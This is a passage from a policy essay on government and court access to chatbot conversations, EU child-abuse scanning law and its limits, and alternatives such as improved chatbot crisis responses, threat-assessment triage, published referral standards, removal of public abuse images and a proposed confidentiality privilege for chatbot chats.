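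In the Maine case, an undercover agent learned of two harmless prompts that the suspect had typed into ChatGPT, and the warrant asked OpenAI for data on the user who had typed them. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre at Stanford, asked what would happen if prosecutors sought such a "reverse prompt warrant" without narrowing it to one person. Many judges have already approved similar warrants for everyone who searched for a certain phrase or was near a certain place. A warrant for every user who asked about a particular poison would require OpenAI to search everyone's conversations, as a scanning mandate does, but only after a crime.

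Whether the US constitution would prevent this is unsettled. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, calls it an open question whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations, although the panellists thought police should generally need a warrant. OpenAI's policy is to give governments data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

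The largest demand for chatbot logs so far came in the copyright lawsuit that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order ended in September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive quoted in Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*, said that users' chats may be "produced in court" whatever their privacy settings. Nobody suspected those users of anything, and no safety law or police force was involved; the publishers could demand the logs because OpenAI had them.

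### Which limits have held

Narrow purposes have held better than broad ones. The EU's Interim Regulation names CSAM and grooming, and nobody has added another crime to it in more than five years. The broader terms "serious crime" and "preventing or detecting crime" were stretched to cover more almost at once. But even a law limited to child abuse can expand within that subject. The planned permanent law would also cover instructions on how to find and abuse children, and the chair's June compromise would let companies search stored files as well as messages.

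EU scanning law has also narrowed, which counts against the idea that scanning powers inevitably expand. The Council dropped compulsory orders in November 2025, and the renewed temporary law excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Both limits are under pressure. The Council still wants a later review of compulsory detection, and Hungary said in a statement in the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) that it accepted the weaker text in the hope that it was "only the first step". Ireland proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption less than five months after Parliament had won it. These attempts are visible through published statements and leaked drafts, so opponents can fight them before they succeed.

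The temporary law lapsed on its expiry date in early April 2026 and was not in force again until late July. But legislators have renewed it twice, and the largest companies kept scanning during the gap. Maria Entuc, writing in the online magazine *The Euroculturer*, suggests that this persistence shows how little choice is left in voluntary scanning. The expiry date still mattered, because the renewal gave Parliament the chance to exclude encrypted messages. The Netherlands refused to support the Council's permanent version, warning that it would end the periodic weighing of detection against privacy and security.

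Expiry dates have had similarly mixed results in the United States. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an end date. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until 2020, when it couldn't agree and they lapsed. An expiry date seems to work when the legislature is divided enough that renewal isn't automatic.

Approval by a judge helps if the judge has to consider a particular person and a serious enough offence. Since 2012 a magistrate has had to approve each covert operation by an English or Welsh council, and councils may use them only to investigate offences that carry at least six months in prison or sales of alcohol and tobacco to children. Under those rules, Poole council could not have followed a family over a school place. Councils' use of the power was already falling before 2012 and kept falling afterwards, so magistrates'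 approval can't explain the whole decline. A judge who approved a search of every ChatGPT user's chats for one phrase would offer much less protection, because most of the people searched would have no connection with the case.

Independent auditors detect the spread of scanning powers more reliably than they stop it. Europol copied more than 60 million messages that police had taken from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and began training models on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor inspected the work and found almost no documentation, and the models never went into use. In January 2022 the Supervisor ordered Europol to erase data after six months if the agency had not linked the people concerned to a crime. That June a new Europol law allowed the agency to keep and analyse much of the data anyway.

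Secrecy weakens outside checks further. The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution*, from February 2025, found that Europol's exchanges with the Commission about the scanning law were meant to inform the legislative proposal, and that the public therefore had a strong claim to see them. Europol released more of the documents but not all, and the Ombudsman closed the case that November.

Another revision of Europol's powers is coming. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU calls for a comprehensive review that goes beyond "targeted amendments". The child abuse law gives Europol access to the EU Centre's data only case by case, and legislators could use the revision to loosen that rule without reopening the law itself.

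## What could answer the same incidents without scanning everyone?

Most alternatives to general scanning still use software that examines content. A chatbot has to recognise a suicidal message to respond to it, and a program that looks for abuse images on public websites uses the same kind of hash list as a messaging company. These measures differ from a scanning mandate because the software either stays out of private messages or keeps what it detects about a user inside the conversation. None of them would have helped in every case.

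### Changing how the chatbot responds

Better chatbot replies would best address cases like those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, whose families blame what the chatbot said. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update in October 2025. In more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated tests rated 91 per cent of the new model's behaviour acceptable, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, which Raine had used.

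OpenAI designed those tests itself, and clinicians who rated the same reply agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, the improvement took only months, and OpenAI achieved it without having to tell anyone about any user.

In 2025 Ryan McBain and other outside researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, but replies to questions of intermediate risk were inconsistent. A teenager who hints at a plan without stating it may well fall into the intermediate group.

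OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes reminders to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and "Quiet Hours" when the chatbot is unavailable. These features suit a case like Setzer's, in which months of conversation had become a relationship. But Quiet Hours would also cut off a teenager in crisis at night from the chatbot's helpline message. Common Sense Media, whose testers found that alerts to parents mostly failed to arrive, judged the whole product an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

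OpenAI announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on seriously hurting another person. The company may pause the account if this happens several times. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that teenagers will get no practical information about weapons, even if nothing suggests they mean harm. This rule might have applied to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described herself to ChatGPT as a minor.

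Ending a chat can deny an attacker advice, but like the ban on Van Rootselaar's account, it leaves a dangerous person with the same idea and nobody stepping in. Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for paused accounts. Such alerts would bring in an adult without calling the police, but only in families with linked accounts, and they would not help when someone moves to a chatbot without safeguards.

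Local chambers of commerce, including Tumbler Ridge's, want Canada to ban children under 16 from AI tools altogether. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, responds that the shooting showed there is no law on what companies must do when they detect danger. The ban also wouldn't have covered the shooter, who was 18. OpenAI opposes excluding teenagers, and its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of those on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information or productivity. The company has a commercial interest in that argument. The case for excluding children is much stronger for companion apps such as Character.AI, where the relationship is the product.

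A chatbot can also hand a suicidal user over to a person. Canada's Bill C-34 would require this, and the Koko trial suggests that a good prompt helps. But if 5 per cent of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning each week accepted a handover, crisis services around the world would receive 60,000 more contacts a week. A law that requires the handover without paying for counsellors would leave many of those people waiting. It would also miss anyone who refuses, as Van Rootselaar might have.

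### Sending serious cases to trained assessors

Attacks on other people are the hardest cases to handle inside the conversation. Under several Canadian proposals, trained assessors would decide whether to involve the police. In *Danger was flagged, but not reported*, Bélisle-Pipon objects that software engineers and content moderators now make a clinical judgement. He proposes that companies send "severely concerning" conversations to an independent digital safety commission. Professional threat assessors there would choose a response, which need not be an armed police visit.

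Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* outlines an American version modelled on CSAM reporting. Companies would have to send a tipline everything their algorithms flagged as a serious threat, and experts would decide what reached the police. Under Bélisle-Pipon's plan, company reviewers would first judge which cases were serious. If companies had to pass on software flags without that review, the tipline would receive nearly all the false alarms.

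Canada already has an agency that works somewhat like this. Banks report suspicious transactions to FINTRAC, a federal centre that decides what to pass to the police, and Diab mentions it as a precedent. Its record is discouraging. A British Columbia inquiry into money laundering, led by Austin Cullen, found in 2022 that the centre had received more than 31 million reports in a year and sent out only about 2,000 intelligence packages. Most of those reports were routine records of large transfers, not suspicions, but Cullen also blamed the law for encouraging banks to report too much, since they could be penalized only for failing to report. A chatbot company would face the same incentive.

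Better evidence comes from a trial in Virginia, where Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 schools either to train teams in assessing pupils' threats or to carry on as before. They reported in 2012 that pupils who had made threats in the trained schools were more likely to receive counselling and much less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial was far too small to show whether assessment prevents attacks, but it does show that trained people respond more helpfully to the same kind of threat, which matters when most of those flagged will never hurt anyone.

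School teams, however, know the pupil and can talk to teachers and parents. An assessor reading a chat log would need similar information. A commission with access to the police records on Van Rootselaar could have judged her account far better than OpenAI's reviewers did. But the commission would also hold a file on everyone a company reported by mistake, so a law would need to say when it must delete those files.

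The number of cases would probably be manageable under OpenAI's present standard. The company made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and only some of those can have concerned Canada. A low threshold would quickly make the number unmanageable. Emily Laidlaw, the Calgary law professor, told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each company, as Ottawa did with OpenAI, so that police and clinicians help design the criteria. That avoids companies over-reporting to protect themselves, but it doesn't cover any company that declines to negotiate.

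The Digital Safety Commission in Bill C-34 would not do this kind of triage. Companies would still decide which cases to refer, and the RCMP would still receive them directly.

### Publishing the rules and the results

Michael Geist thinks governments should start by requiring companies to publish their standards for escalating a case beyond a flag or a ban, and to report yearly totals of what they pass to the authorities. A government that found the standards too strict could then develop uniform ones. Geist would judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it, not by what a user later did. Owen and Hayes of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy similarly want companies to publish plans that a regulator can review, instead of relying on internal policies that become known only after a tragedy.

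Disclosure might have changed OpenAI's decision before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, though it would not have stopped the shooting on its own. OpenAI would have had to defend its threshold in public before anyone died, and police or psychiatrists could have told it that few attackers name a target, a means and a date.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to publishing account bans, error rates or referrals by country. OpenAI also gave no earlier figure to compare with the 200-plus referrals.

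OpenAI did say that its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to news of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. A court released the man on 13 August, after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Police must therefore have arrested him in June, before the quarter OpenAI was counting. He denies the accusation, and his lawyer says investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Nobody can assess a conversation properly from one side, and a published standard could require companies to send both.

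A useful report would give the number of conversations flagged, reviewed by people, and referred to the police, along with what the police found. Companies don't know what the police found unless the police tell them, so a disclosure law would have to cover the police as well, which C-34 does not. The bill would let the Commission give accredited researchers access to companies' data, but in the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the company must withhold the circumstances of every police notification from them. Researchers could count the referrals but not learn how many were mistaken. The Commission would see those circumstances, so only it could publish an error rate.

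It won't exist for some time, because the bill leaves roughly 50 important decisions to the cabinet and the Commission (Geist, 2026, *Regulator First, Rules Later*).

### Removing abuse images that anyone can reach

Much abuse material is on ordinary websites and file hosts, where investigators can look for it without opening anyone's messages. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, runs a program called Project Arachnid that crawls the public web, compares files with known abuse images and sends removal notices to the companies hosting them. The charity reported in 2021 that half of the images came down within a day, but the slowest tenth took more than 42 days. Nearly half of the images it detected were ones it had already flagged to the same company. The hosts could have prevented those repeats by checking new uploads against the earlier notices.

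The same year, journalists from the German public broadcaster's programmes *Panorama* and *STRG_F* collected links from a large abuse forum and sent them to the file hosts, which nobody had asked to remove the material. The hosts deleted more than 13 terabytes, mostly within two days. The Federal Criminal Police Office knew of such forums but was not systematically getting the files removed. Removal may be the quickest help available to a survivor whose images are circulating, and it requires staff more than new powers.

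C-34 would give social media companies 24 hours to block content that sexually victimises a child after they identify it or a user flags it. They could dismiss frivolous flags, and the person who posted the content could contest the decision afterwards. The rule fits the Grok images well, because victims and other users could see many of them. Since May 2026, the American Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

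Companies can also warn people who search for abuse images. From March 2022 the pornography site Pornhub, working with two British charities, showed a warning and a simple chatbot to British users who entered search terms from a long list linked to child abuse. The chatbot offered a confidential helpline. Joel Scanlan and colleagues at the University of Tasmania found that such searches fell over the following 18 months. The chatbot appeared 2.8 million times but led to only about 68 calls and chats with the helpline. The trial had no comparison group, so other changes on the site may explain some of the fall. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced similar messages in November 2026, intended to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help.

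None of this affects two people who exchange images privately and never post them. Removal also doesn't identify the child, and a host that deletes a file without keeping a copy for the police may destroy evidence.

### Investigating suspects, and the people nobody suspects

Police have broken up some of the largest abuse networks without general scanning of messages. They traced Bitcoin payments to Welcome to Video, a site run from South Korea, and had arrested 337 people and rescued at least 23 children by October 2019. In March 2025 German and Dutch authorities seized the server of Kidflix, a streaming site with about 1.8 million users. Investigators identified nearly 1,400 suspects and protected 39 children. With more investigators, police could attempt more such operations and work through the backlogs of reports in Sweden and Denmark.

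Parliament's plan for court orders against specific users would support this work by letting the police see whom a known offender writes to. Detectives and children's groups object that somebody has to become a suspect first. The Houston case, for example, began only when Google's software flagged the man's email. Even the Kidflix investigation may have benefited from scanning, because Europol matched most of the suspects to records it already held, and some of those could have come from companies' reports.

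User reports can detect some abuse without scanning everyone. In a 2021 survey by Riana Pfefferkorn, online services, including some of the largest, rated user reports the most useful way to detect most kinds of abuse. The exception was child abuse images, for which they preferred automated scanning. That makes sense, because a child whose photograph is passed between two strangers never sees the chat and so can't report it.

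So the objection is largely right about private trading of images, where the alternatives don't fully replace hash matching. It is a much weaker argument for reading text, because a groomed child can sometimes report the adult, and behavioural signals like Meta's can reveal him without anyone reading his messages.

### Making chatbot conversations confidential

Some proposals would instead protect what people tell a chatbot, as the law protects what they tell a doctor or lawyer. They respond to the fear that keeps people from asking for help and to the growing use of chat logs in court. Sam Altman has called for this since 2025. In November 2025, the historian Nils Gilman argued in the *New York Times* for an "AI interaction privilege" covering conversations in which people seek advice or emotional support.

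Confidentiality requires a professional not to disclose what a patient says, while privilege lets the patient keep it out of court even when a judge would otherwise order its release. American law already has a limited form of confidentiality for messages. Van Dort explains that the Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from giving the government the contents of customers' messages, but makes an exception if a company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Act also lets the police obtain the contents with a warrant.

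The model for privilege is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court protected what a police officer had told her therapist after she shot and killed a man. The Court reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that patients can't rely on a privilege if a judge may later decide that the evidence matters more. It also thought that little evidence would be lost, because many patients would not have made the admissions without the privilege. The same may be true of some chatbot users, but many others already confide without any protection, so a privilege would keep evidence that does exist out of court.

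Supporters of the privilege generally accept an exception for threats to life, and its wording would matter as much as the privilege itself. An exception for an imminent danger to an identifiable person would resemble the rules for therapists, while one for any reasonable suspicion of a risk would leave users about as exposed as they are now. Bélisle-Pipon thinks Canada's emergency exception was written for clear-cut crises and leaves companies unsure when a chat log qualifies, which makes doing nothing safer for them. A clear rule on when companies may disclose chats could therefore help both users who want privacy and people in danger.

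Critics object that therapists earn the protection through training, a licence and duties to the patient, and that a company selling subscriptions has none of these. People also use one chatbot for recipes, tax returns and suicidal thoughts, often in the same conversation, so a judge would have to decide which parts counted as seeking help. The police would lose the kind of evidence they have used against suspected arsonists and vandals, though they would keep their other evidence.

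The most troubling objection to a privilege is that it could keep evidence from victims' families. A privilege belongs to the patient, so Adam Raine's parents could probably have waived it on his behalf. But the Tumbler Ridge families need Van Rootselaar's messages, and whoever controls her estate could refuse to release them. OpenAI opposed disclosure of those logs, and a privilege would have given it a stronger reason to refuse. Lawmakers could avoid this by barring companies from relying on the privilege in lawsuits about their own conduct, and by letting a judge release a dead user's conversations to the people that user harmed.
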